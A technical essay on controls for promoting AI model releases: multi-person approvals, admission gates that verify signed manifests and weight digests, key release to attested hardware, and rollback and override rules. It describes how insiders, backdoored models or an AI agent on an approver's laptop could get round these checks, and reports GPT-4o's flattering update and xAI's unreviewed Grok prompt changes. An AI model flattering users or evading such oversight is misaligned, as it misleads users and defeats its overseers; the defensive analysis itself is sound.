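Requiring approval from any two of five people is about five times as safe as relying on one named person, and requiring three of five is about 250 times as safe. A larger pool adds risk because an attacker has more accounts to choose from. A company that lets any two of twenty engineers approve a release has three times the risk of a company that relies on one named person. Lists of approvers tend to grow for convenience, so somebody should prune them.

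The risk also depends on whether the requester's own approval counts. Suppose the attacker has already taken over the account that files the request, and its owner is one of the five approvers. If that account's approval counts towards the two required, the attacker needs only one of the other four accounts and has a 7.8% chance of success. If it doesn't, the attacker needs two of the four, and the chance falls to 0.23%.

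The 2% is invented, and nobody publishes a real figure. The comparison between the rules is more useful than any single number, but it holds only if the accounts fail independently.

### When the approvers fail together

At most companies, the approvers' accounts are not independent. One administrator can often reset every approver's password or register a new security key for each of them. The same management system installs software on all their laptops, and the same login provider verifies their identities. An attacker who takes over any of these can issue every approval.

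If c is the chance of such an event, the attacker's overall chance becomes c + (1 − c) × P, which can't fall below c. In the last column of the table, requiring three approvers instead of two lowers the risk only from 1.4% to 1.0%, and requiring all five would barely lower it further. A developer in this position should work on the shared system first.

In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, Adkins, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) identify a key weakness of multi-party authorisation in large organisations. Everyone involved uses the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several. They recommend requiring a further authorisation from a separate, hardened device such as a phone.

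The separate device also helps when a laptop is compromised. The laptop can show a reviewer the digest 52d8 while sending a different digest to the security key for signature. The device's screen shows what the key is about to sign, which lets the reviewer catch the substitution.

Several other measures reduce c:

- The deployment service checks each approval against a stored list of the approvers' public keys instead of trusting a login session, so a compromised login provider can't forge one.
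- Registering a new key for an approver takes two people from different teams.
- At least one required approver belongs to a department with its own administrators.

The last of these costs the most because it requires a second set of laptop administrators, which few companies want. It's probably worth it for the handful of people who can approve a model for the whole fleet.

### Three in the morning

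A higher k makes attacks harder but also slows legitimate work. Suppose a released model starts giving dangerous answers at night, and the engineer on duty has a 50% chance of reaching each of five approvers within fifteen minutes. The chance of reaching at least two of them is 81%, but the chance of reaching at least three is only 50%, so a rule requiring three approvals would leave the bad model running for more than fifteen minutes half the time.

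Approvers in different time zones and an on-call rota help a good deal, but the most effective measure is to approve the rollback in advance. The approval record above names 0b6c as the release to return to, so the engineer can undo the promotion without another approval, but only by returning to that manifest. The developer should withdraw this permission if it finds a weakness in 0b6c, because an attacker could use it to bring the weakness back. Most developers also need a logged emergency override of the normal checks for problems that a rollback can't solve.

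### What the companies have disclosed

In a July 2023 post on securing frontier models, Anthropic called for two-party control of every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying advanced models. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. An employee would ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even young AI labs without large budgets could do this, and said it was putting the controls in place itself.

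Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page its non-binding plans from October 2024 to require review of production code and have the security team review every infrastructure change. New production infrastructure would have to be defined in code before going live so that reviewers could read it.

By May 2025, Anthropic reported that employees who needed access to model weights had to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expired automatically. For code repositories containing model weights and security infrastructure, Anthropic had added extra reviews for some changes, made signed commits mandatory and named teams as owners of critical parts. It listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as work still to do, so some ways round the controls remained.

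OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes similar controls. Its AccessManager service sends each access request to the approvers that OpenAI's policies specify. Access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from more than one person and expires after a set time. OpenAI also requires more than one person to approve infrastructure code before it is merged into the branch that triggers deployment. Google's closest equivalent is Binary Authorization for Borg, the system SLSA is based on.

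Most of these controls govern who may read the weights or change the code, but a promotion needs a different kind of approval. For example, two people could properly grant an engineer eight hours of access to the weights, and the engineer could overwrite them in that time. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has publicly described an approval tied to the digest of a release. The closest is a requirement in Anthropic's report that cloud partners have approval controls for model deployments, multi-party code review and integrity checks. The companies may well do more than they publish, since they have good reason to keep the details from attackers.

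### Approving the files and deciding to release

Different people should answer the technical and policy questions at this stage. The technical question is whether these exact files are the ones the developer trained, converted and tested, which an engineer can answer from signed evidence in an hour. The policy question is whether the company should release a model with these abilities and risks, and executives may need weeks to decide.

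Executives may approve "the new model" after reading a report on model a41f while engineers deploy a different one. To prevent this, the company can record the executives' decision as a signed statement that names the manifest's digest, and attach it to the promotion request as evidence. Routine changes, such as a reworded prompt, can rely on the earlier policy decision if they stay within its limits.

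Very few people often make the policy decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. Both that officer and the chief executive must approve the company's periodic Risk Reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve a report only when its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks that other developers already create.

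Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a corporate governance body to judge the safety case adequate before a model with certain dangerous abilities becomes generally available. At both companies, and at Anthropic, insiders make the final judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises only to make a good argument for each release, and "They decide what is a good argument." A technical approval system can't answer that objection, but it can show who decided, when, and about which files.

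### Internal use before the audit is finished

Companies usually use a model internally before releasing it to the public. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the safety organisation Apollo Research argue that internal deployment deserves its own oversight, partly because a company may use its newest system to automate AI research. They recommend a dedicated board to oversee internal deployment decisions and a separate team to supervise them day to day.

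For most of 2026, Anthropic had a published rule on this, which appears in *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of completed or dropped targets. Under the rule, the Responsible Scaling Officer could, and usually would, allow temporary internal use of a new model before its alignment audit was complete. The company then had to finish the audit and seek another approval "within a reasonable period of time".

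Anthropic retired the goal containing that rule on 19 October 2026, saying it wanted to reflect on which alignment goals work best, and did not replace it in the roadmap it published that day. Under the July policy, which still applies, the officer approves deployments, and the company publishes an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. Later Risk Reports review whether the internal deployments in between were reasonable. These rules do not make employees wait for an audit, and Anthropic no longer promises a second approval.

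The August 2026 Risk Report covers a system called Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes it as for internal use only and somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

Early internal use is justified because employees find problems that tests miss and a company can monitor its own staff closely. The weakness of the retired rule was the word "reasonable", which sets no deadline. Software could enforce the promise if the approval covered only internal servers and expired after, say, 30 days. The model would then stop loading unless someone signed a second approval. The expiry would have to apply to use of the model as well as to the start of the rollout, which is practical for an internal trial.

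Early partners can also get a model before the public does. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that launch partners had Claude Mythos Preview well before 7 April 2026 and that Anthropic's policy required it to publish a discussion of the model's risks on release. Anthropic's current policy ties that duty to public deployment. If each approval specifies its audience, the company has a dated record of who got the model when, which makes such disputes easier to settle.

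### Two failures from 2025

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, had two unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt within three months. In February 2025 users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, wrote on X that an employee had pushed the change believing it would help, and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out.

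On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had modified the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change violated company policy and circumvented the existing code review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock.

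xAI had a review rule in May, but its servers accepted a prompt that had not gone through review. The company did not name the person who bypassed the rule or explain how they did it. Someone with a password can bypass review wherever it happens in one system and production reads its configuration from another. A signed manifest that included the prompt would have helped only if the servers had refused to run anything that didn't match it.

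OpenAI's failure was different because nobody broke a rule. On 25 April 2025 the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of how it approved the update. Its automated tests looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, and it decided to launch based on the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

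OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began returning to the previous version the next day. The full rollback took about 24 hours, which the company attributed to keeping the service stable. The delay matters for anyone who counts on a quick rollback outside working hours, since carrying out the rollback may take longer than approving it.

More signatures would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, because the approvers agreed to release it. They had evidence on both sides and gave the metrics more weight than the testers' concerns. OpenAI's main remedy was to commit to blocking launches over behaviour problems, such as deception or personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. This is close to Koch's rule that a pass must not cancel a failure. Applied to an approval system, it would mean that a tester's recorded objection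 holds up the request until a named person answers it in writing.

### Rubber stamps, delay and collusion

The most common objection is that reviewers will click "approve" without looking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides some evidence for this. It used to ask its user for permission before each action, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each as they saw more. The 93% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most requests may have deserved approval. But if we pessimistically assume that each reviewer would approve a malicious promotion 93% of the time, two independent reviewers would both approve it 86% of the time, so the second reviewer would add very little protection.

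Anthropic responded by letting software approve the safer actions, so that people saw fewer requests. A developer can similarly have software check a promotion's digests and signatures, which people do badly, and give each reviewer a specific question to answer. The evaluation reviewer might confirm that the tests covered 7be2 and not a41f. The production reviewer might explain every line in the list of differences. Model promotions are much rarer than coding actions, so fatigue should be less of a problem, but it is a real risk for prompt changes, which are more frequent.

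People also complain most about delay on those frequent changes. Keeping two approvers for every change and narrowing what they have to check is a better way to save time than requiring two for new weights and only one for a new prompt. xAI's case involved only a prompt, and an attacker will pick whichever route has the weakest rule.

A two-person rule fails if both people collude. NIST suggests rotating the people who hold these duties, so that a conspirator can't count on a particular partner. Requiring reviewers from different departments or adding a third approver also helps, but none of these measures stops a group that is large or senior enough.

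An order from above is more likely than a conspiracy. Executives are among the insiders Banerjee and Aarne worried about, and a junior reviewer may not feel able to refuse one. Reviewers should report to someone other than the requester's manager and have a safe way to raise concerns. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. Reports about the officer can go to a board member. Because staff report breaches after they happen, this channel deters misuse more than it prevents it.

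The objections make two-person approval less useful, but it still helps. Even if the second reviewer is careless, an attacker still has to involve another person, which leaves another signature and someone who may remember the request when something goes wrong.

### Can an AI be the second party?

Claude now writes a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). People can't read all of that code carefully, so there is strong pressure to let an AI model review it. Anthropic already uses Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files and for minor updates to changes that reviewers have already approved.

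AI reviewers can find real problems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the August 2026 Risk Report. Mowshowitz notes that Claude's review raised a concern he shared, that a developer that knows what its alignment tests measure may shape the model to suit them.

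SLSA counts only humans as trusted reviewers of source code, so an AI's consent can't be one of the two approvals there. Koch reaches a similar answer by sorting independence into five grades. In the lowest, an agent checks its own work in the same session. The second uses a fresh session, and the third uses a separate reviewing role with protected inputs. The fourth requires a reviewer who can't modify the work or the criteria, and the fifth requires a qualified person or team from a separate part of the organisation or from outside it. Koch argues that using another prompt or another model isn't enough to bring a second AI call up to the top two grades.

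Suppose a model misses a certain kind of malicious change 10% of the time. Two independent reviewers with that error rate would both miss it 1% of the time, but two copies of the same model tend to overlook the same things, so both would miss it close to 10% of the time. If someone has planted a backdoor in the model, both copies have it. A model from another company would be more independent, but that company would then have a say in what the developer releases, and the developer would have to show it confidential material.

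A system that only counts accounts would let an AI agent with access to two of them request a change from one and approve it from the other. The system therefore needs to know which person is responsible for each account.

Requiring people to review everything can tire them into approving everything. That is a fair objection for ordinary code, where AI review of routine changes is probably better than a glance from an overworked engineer. It is weaker for promotions, which are few enough for two people to examine properly. A sensible arrangement lets an AI reviewer's objection hold up a request until a person resolves it, but doesn't count the AI's approval towards the two required approvals.

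Human approvers also need protection from their own AI tools. If all five ask the same model to summarise the evidence, that model has more influence over the release than any one of them, so at least one should read the test results directly. An agent running on an approver's laptop may also be able to use any login session open there. Anthropic's physical security key is a good defence against this if it needs a touch for every signature, because an agent can't physically touch the key.

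## Enforcing the approval where servers load the model

If no machine checks an approval, people with deployment rights can ignore it. Two reviewers have signed promotion 118, so manifest 52d8 may replace the old release. Suppose an engineer who can start jobs in the second cloud then enters the path of a research model in the configuration of 50 servers. The servers will run the research model, even though the signed approval is for manifest 52d8, because they load whatever path they receive.

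Kubernetes, an open-source system many companies use to start and manage containers across a cluster of machines, works this way by default. *Kube Policies BinauthZ*, from the payments company Block, explains that Kubernetes will fetch and run any container image it has an address for, even if somebody swapped the image after the build. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* adds that insiders can bypass the build pipeline and that a developer can deploy a test program to production by accident. xAI's review rule for prompts failed at the same point in May 2025, when its servers accepted a prompt nobody had reviewed.

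An admission gate closes this gap. It is software that checks the evidence for a release and refuses to run a model that fails.

### The checks in order

To load a model, a node sends the gate the digest of a release manifest, not a name or a path. The gate then follows these steps.

1. Read the manifest. The gate fetches it, hashes it and confirms that the result is the digest the node asked for.
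2. Verify the signature. It has to come from the release signing service, and a valid signature from anyone else counts for nothing.
3. Check the provenance against policy. The policy lists the statements a release needs, such as the training chain, the repeated conversion and the test report, and who must sign each one. It also bans file formats that can run code when a program opens them, such as Python's pickle.
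4. Check the approvals and their expiry.
5. Check that nobody has withdrawn the release since.
6. Hash the weights while they load.
7. Allow, quarantine or refuse, and write a record of the decision.

The approvals for 52d8 expired on 7 March, but that date limits only when the rollout can start. The gate therefore checks that the rollout began within the approval window, using the start time that the deployment service signs into an activation record when it uses up the approval. A compromised deployment service could backdate that record, so the time should come from a log that its administrators can't edit.

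Here is a short version of the policy in pseudocode.

```
load(node, M):                      # M = digest of a release manifest
  manifest = fetch(M)
  if hash(manifest) != M                          -> refuse
  if signer(manifest) != release signing service  -> refuse

  for each statement the policy requires:
    if missing                                    -> quarantine
    if wrong signer, builder or digest            -> refuse

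  if valid approvals (without requester) < 2      -> refuse
  if rollout began outside approval window        -> refuse

  list = newest signed release list
  if list is more than 24 hours old               -> quarantine
  if M not in list for this group of nodes        -> refuse

  for each file in manifest:
    hash the file while copying it into memory
    if digest differs                             -> erase, refuse
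  allow

any error in the gate itself                      -> quarantine
every decision                                    -> signed record
```

The node stays out of service after either a quarantine or a refusal. Quarantine is for missing evidence, which somebody can supply before trying again. A refusal means that the evidence contradicts the request, so it raises an alarm that the team running the node can't clear. The gate hashes files as they arrive, so some bytes are in memory before the result is known. The node must not answer any user until the last digest matches.

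The table runs three requests through this policy.

| Check | 52d8, node restarts on 20 June | 52d8, one weight file altered | 0b6c, withdrawn on 12 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest and signer | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Required statements | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Approvals and rollout date | Pass, rollout began 5 March | Pass | Pass |
| Release list | Listed | Listed | Not listed: refuse |
| File digests | Match | Mismatch: refuse | Not reached |

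In the second case, an administrator in the second cloud has overwritten a weight file with a retrained version. All the signatures are still valid, and only the last check fails. If the administrator also edits the manifest to match the new file, the manifest's digest is no longer 52d8 and the first check fails instead. Nodes that are already running keep the correct weights in memory. If 2% of that cloud's 500 nodes restart each day, it loses about ten nodes a day, which leaves time to restore the file. A mismatch on a single node probably means a bad disk, whereas a mismatch on every node that restarts points to the shared storage.

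In the third case, the developer found a weakness in the previous release, 0b6c, and removed it from the release list. An attacker restores that release's files, manifest, signature and approvals. Because these are all authentic, only the release list stops the nodes from loading the release. The attacker could then show the nodes a copy of the list from before 12 March, so the policy rejects any copy more than 24 hours old.

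### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has long used such a gate, Binary Authorization for Borg, to defend ordinary software against insiders, and SLSA grew out of it. Google (2019) published the first description of it. Borg starts programs, called jobs, on Google's machines, and handles more than 4 billion containers a week, according to Lees and Chuvakin (2025) in *How Google Does It*.

Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system in which each job runs under a service identity, and each service has a policy that defines which code and configuration may run under that identity. By default, the code must come from the official source repository through a build that produces signed provenance, and any configuration must go through the same review as code. Google keeps the human-readable source for at least 18 months. Changing a policy is a code change and needs review.

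When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller queries the gate to check whether the job meets the policy. If it does, the controller issues the certificate that the job uses to prove its identity to other services. The check applies even if the person submitting the job is authorized to deploy.

The gate is effective because a program without a certificate can't prove to Google's other services that it is allowed to have user data. A model developer can copy this design. The gate would give each node a short-lived certificate after allowing 52d8, and the system that distributes users' requests would send them only to nodes with a certificate. If an engineer disabled the gate on a node, that node would receive no user requests.

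Google describes two enforcement modes and a way round them.

| | What happens |
|---|---|
| Deploy-time enforcement | Borg doesn't start a job that fails the policy |
| Continuous verification | At least once a day, software compares jobs with the current policy and tells the owners about any that fail |
| Emergency override | A flag starts the job anyway; the developer must give a justification |

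The daily check notifies people but doesn't stop the job. That makes sense for a search engine, where stopping a service could do more harm than an outdated policy. If a model turns out to have a backdoor, the developer should also stop sending it requests as soon as it is removed from the release list.

Google sells a version of the system to its cloud customers. Google Cloud's *Key concepts* describes a blocking mode and a "dry run" mode that lets everything through and logs what it would have blocked. Lees and Chuvakin report that Google began with dry runs, which avoided disruption, but the operations team spent its time repairing problems instead of preventing them. Google now usually enforces the rules from the start on new projects, after a brief trial to check that they are right. A model developer with one release path has few old systems to clean up and can do the same.

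The precedent for enforcing approval is weaker for models than for the software around them. Google Cloud says human review before deployment doesn't suit iterative machine-learning development, and says only that alternative controls compensate. Services without sensitive data may run under a looser policy, or none. In 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote that software can decide automatically whether a model is acceptable in production once an organisation has provenance for every step, but Google was still building that provenance.

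Lees and Chuvakin also point out that an attacker who takes over one check, such as the vulnerability scanner, still has to get past the others. But an attacker who takes over the gate itself, or the central team that writes its policies, doesn't have to get past the other checks. At Google, one team often shapes the rules for many others.

### A promotion gate for models

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026), a position paper, describes a gate designed specifically for models. The gate sits in front of any trusted environment, including those for training, fine-tuning and deployment. It checks the file format, then any signatures and provenance, then scans the packages and files for malicious code. A company that already runs security monitoring can feed in those results too. The gate allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and always writes a machine-readable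 record.

In their worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint from a public site. The checkpoint has no identified signer, and its format can run code on loading. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing and how to fix it, for instance by repackaging the weights in a safe format. If the company then loads the file in a sandbox and sees it start unexpected programs or contact the internet, the gate blocks it.

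The three Glasgow researchers chose quarantine as the default because so few public models carry trustworthy provenance. But when a developer loads its own release, its pipeline should already have signed everything, so the developer should investigate a missing statement before anyone supplies a new one. The researchers' gate checks claims about how a model was made and what tests it passed, but it doesn't count human approvals, so it would replace only part of the policy above.

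Tan and colleagues have no results yet, but they plan to run the gate against a compromised software package, a collection of malicious files from Hugging Face, and deliberately backdoored checkpoints. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. A gate that quarantined every file would score 100% on that measure, so the planned count of false alarms on clean models is just as important.

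### Model delivery in Kubernetes

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines where such a check can go. Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, an open-source platform for serving models on Kubernetes, and wrote two of the four delivery methods he compares.

Kubernetes can run a check at admission, after someone submits a job and before any machine starts it. The check covers the job's description but not the weights themselves. This is sufficient if the weights are in a container image that the description identifies by digest, because the software that later fetches the image accepts only content matching that digest. But most KServe users keep weights as loose files in cloud storage. The description then contains a path, and a separate program downloads the files some time after the check, so someone can change them in between. Kliukovkin concludes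 that the check belongs at admission when the description identifies the exact bytes, and otherwise in the program that downloads them.

He timed three of the four methods on one rented server, using a small test model whose files he padded with random data to the size of real language models. The times below are medians for 140 GB, about the size of a 70-billion-parameter model.

| How the weights arrive | Can an admission check vouch for them? | First start on a node | Later start on that node |
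|---|---|---|---|
| Container image that Kubernetes mounts directly | Yes | 76 minutes | 11.7 seconds |
| Container image running beside the model server | Yes | 77 minutes | 15.8 seconds |
| Download from storage | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |
| Container image that KServe's own program downloads | No | Not measured | Not measured |

Container images take twice as long to load the first time because the node writes them to disk and then unpacks them. After that, the node keeps a copy, while the storage method downloads everything again for each start.

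A later start, at 11.7 seconds, can't have included a fresh hash of the files, because reading 140 GB in that time would take 12 GB per second, roughly 90 times what the test server's disk could deliver. Someone who altered the copy on the node's disk would therefore go unnoticed. Kliukovkin deliberately excludes this attacker. He trusts the node, the cluster's administrators and the job description, and distrusts only the storage and the network. A developer worried about its own infrastructure staff needs a further check as the weights go from disk into memory.

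For the storage method, he found that hashing the files to verify them added less than 0.1% to the download time when done during the download, and 53% when done in a second pass afterwards. On the same server, a second pass over the running example's 400 GB would add nearly an hour to every start. Hashing during the download added so little time partly because the download was slow, at about 63 MB per second, which one processor core can easily keep up with. A fleet that reads several gigabytes per second would need to hash in parallel.

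Kliukovkin found that checking a model's signature when a server downloads it "remains manual". The closest thing to an automatic gate is a Sigstore add-on, described in *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*. The add-on inserts a small program that verifies the model's signature before the main container starts, and the server doesn't start if verification fails. Sigstore calls the add-on alpha software. The add-on acts only on jobs that carry a particular label when they are created, so an engineer can avoid the check by leaving the label off, unless a separate rule requires the label.

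Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download program, and in July the community was still reviewing the design. In "enforce" mode, the server won't start if the check finds a mismatch, the signature is missing, or the checker crashes. A missing signature blocks startup because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. A "warn" mode reports the problem but still starts the server. He treats it as a temporary step for existing fleets that offers no protection.

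Two details of his design would be easy to get wrong elsewhere. The policy has to name the expected model and, where possible, its version, as well as the signer. Also, when only the main container restarts, Kubernetes doesn't rerun the preparatory step, so the server reuses files on the node's disk that haven't been checked since the first start.

### Releasing a key only to approved machines

An administrator with full control of a node can remove the gate from it. Encrypting the weights makes a refusal harder to ignore, because a node without the key has 400 GB of meaningless data. In the running example, it works like this:

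1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts only the encrypted copy in each cloud.
2. A node starts the serving software inside a trusted execution environment, and the hardware hashes that software to get a measurement, as for an isolated builder.
3. The node asks a key broker, a service the developer controls, for the decryption key. The broker replies with a random challenge that works once.
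4. The processor signs a report that contains the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key that the node has just made.
5. The broker checks the signature, the challenge and whether the measurement is on its approved list. It then encrypts the decryption key with the node's temporary key.
6. The node decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The challenge stops an attacker from replaying an old report, and the temporary key stops them from relaying a report from an honest machine, since only that machine can read the reply. The GPU needs the same protection because, as the AI company Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out, weights and prompts also pass through its memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a similar sequence in which the model's provider verifies the machine before handing over the key.

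This design mainly prevents theft by keeping unapproved machines from reading the weights. A machine can still serve an attacker's own model, which needs no key. To prevent such a swap, the approved serving software must refuse any files not listed in the manifest, and the developer must send users' requests only to machines that have passed the check. The measurement then helps protect integrity because it shows that the machine is running the version of the serving software the developer approved.

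In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells hardware-isolated computing, published an open format for such rules called the Weight Custody Manifest. It is meant to protect a developer's weights from the customer whose machines run them. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence a machine must supply. The model's developer and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The broker must be set up in advance to trust a particular manifest, because anyone can write a lenient policy and sign it correctly. Machines must also renew their permission, and one that misses a renewal must stop serving the model and erase its key.

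According to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two public clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the node as one ordinary Python program, with made-up hardware reports and a placeholder key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one. The format's 91 public tests also pass, but they use invented hardware certificates and skip the GPU's cryptography. They show that the rules work as written, but not whether a real chip would enforce them.

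Siddique also notes that an approved measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe, so a serving program with an export function can still export the weights. He adds that a line of Python marking a key as erased doesn't prove that the key has left the machine's memory. Pogorelec notes a more basic problem: a broker can't tell a genuine chip's signature from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from the chip. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware.

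Routine operations also get harder. Every update to the serving software changes its measurement, so the developer has to approve the new measurement before the rollout or the broker will reject every updated node. If nodes renew hourly, a broker outage of more than an hour stops the whole fleet. In February 2026, Anthropic listed a feasibility study of confidential computing for the whole life of a model among its candidate research projects, but by April it had picked two others.

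### Loading in a partner's cloud

In the running example, another company owns half of the fleet, and its administrators control the machines that run the developer's software. Cohere's *Security Model* states that without confidential computing, the infrastructure provider can read anything in a host's memory. A provider with that much control can usually change the memory too.

| | What the developer can check itself | What it takes on trust |
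|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | Digests, which its own software computes during loading | That nobody alters the weights in memory afterwards |
| Serving software | Its signature and, with isolated hardware, its measurement | The chip maker, or without isolated hardware the whole machine |
| Answers | A sample, compared with a reference copy of the model | That the cloud treats sampled requests like any others |
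| The partner's staff | Audit reports | That the controls work between audits |

This assumes that the developer runs its own software on rented machines. If the partner runs the serving software as its own product, the partner also supplies the digests, so the developer is checking one of the partner's statements against another. Isolated hardware helps most in this case, because the chip maker's signature doesn't depend on the partner's statements.

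NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns roles for running proprietary models on other companies' machines. The platform operator runs the hosts, firmware updates, network and storage. The other parties rely on it to keep the model available and to start the protected environment correctly. The operator can therefore switch the model off, but it must never receive the model's keys or unencrypted weights.

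Anthropic's May 2025 report requires partners to have audit logging, logical separation, protections against insiders and penetration tests, beyond approval controls, code review and integrity checks. These requirements are part of a standard on weight theft, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it confirms that partners comply. It would help if contracts gave the developer each node's signed load records directly, instead of a yearly statement that the partner checks integrity.

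Anthropic is also taking over part of the partner's role, which replaces the cloud company's administrators with Anthropic's own among the people who could tamper with a model. In October 2026 it added security goals for physical data centres and for the platform its software runs on, because it is building its own sites and running more of its systems directly on the hardware. It also plans to run models in isolated environments soon.

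### Checking the answers after loading

A gate checks the weights once, as they load, so it won't catch an attacker who later changes them in memory or reroutes requests to another server. In 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a prototype of "provable inference", a technique meant to tie each output to a specific set of weights, by 30 September. It reasoned that sophisticated attackers might modify its models after training to sabotage its work or use the models for their own ends.

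Anthropic reported in its October update that the prototype runs on production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all of its internal token traffic, which has revealed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it expects several methods to contribute and thinks the old name suggested one narrow approach.

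A signature on a stream of tokens shows that nobody changed them between one machine and the next, but it doesn't verify the weights of the model that produced them. Tokens from a swapped model would also have a valid signature if that model ran on a machine with a signing key. The one fault suggests that the signatures can detect rare errors, but it was an accident, so it is little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker.

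Anthropic hasn't published how the prototype ties outputs to weights. One possible method is to rerun a sample of requests on a separate machine with a trusted copy of the weights and compare the token probabilities. Suppose one of the 1,000 nodes runs a swapped model and answers 100,000 requests a day. If the checker reruns one request in 10,000, it tests that node about ten times a day, so an entirely different model would be caught quickly. A carefully edited copy is harder to catch, because different chips and batch sizes already change the probabilities slightly. The checker has to tolerate those differences, so an attacker can try to keep the effects of the edit equally small.

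A mathematical proof would avoid the tolerance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* notes that a zero-knowledge proof can guarantee that a particular model produced an output, but slows the model by several orders of magnitude. If the model ran 1,000 times slower, a one-second answer would take nearly 17 minutes.

### Rollback and emergency override

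Every gate needs a quick way to roll back to the last good release and a way to bypass the gate when it malfunctions. Attackers can use either to get around the normal approvals. The limits below are a reasonable starting point, though having limits matters more than the exact times.

| | Rollback | Emergency override |
|---|---|---|
| Who may invoke it | The engineer on duty, alone | Two people from different teams, each with a physical key |
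| What it can load | Only the earlier manifest named in the approval | One manifest, which the request identifies by digest |
| Which checks still apply | All of them | Signature, release list and file digests |
| How long it lasts | Seven days, then a normal approval | Twelve hours, then the nodes stop receiving requests |
| Review | Next working day | Next working day, by someone who took no part |

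An engineer can roll back alone because reviewers approved the rollback target when they approved the promotion. Removing 0b6c from the release list withdraws that permission. The rollback should restore the whole manifest, because restoring only the old weights could pair them with a new prompt or filter that nobody has tested them with.

Rollback is fast only if the old files are stored nearby. Kliukovkin's measurements suggest keeping the previous release on each node's disk, since restarting from there took seconds instead of 40 minutes. This takes 400 GB per node, and the node still has to hash the old files while loading them.

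The override is the more attractive target, and an attacker can create the emergency that justifies using it. Suppose someone with write access to the second cloud's storage deletes the signatures and leaves their own model in the folder. The gate correctly turns away every node that restarts, and the service runs short of machines. If an engineer then switches the gate off to restore capacity, the nodes load the attacker's model. Kliukovkin accepts that strict enforcement lets an attacker cause such an outage, and he is right that an outage is better than serving unknown weights. But that argument holds only if the override can't let the attacker's weights load. The override should therefore waive the provenance and approval checks for one named manifest, but never the check that the files match it. Storing signatures and manifests in a second place, under different administrators, would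 remove most of the pressure to use the override.

Google's version relies more on visibility. An engineer who uses the emergency flag must submit a justification. The system saves a reference to a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google also treats the flag as a backup in case the gate itself fails. Its published description doesn't include a second approver or a time limit, but the daily check looks for jobs started this way. That may be enough for ordinary services, because engineers can read the snapshot the next day and see what ran. A model developer has more reason to require a second person's approval beforehand, because people can't read weights the way they read code.

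An AI agent that monitors the service could reasonably trigger a rollback, since a rollback can only return the fleet to a release that people have approved. The agent shouldn't be able to invoke the override, and the physical keys prevent that.

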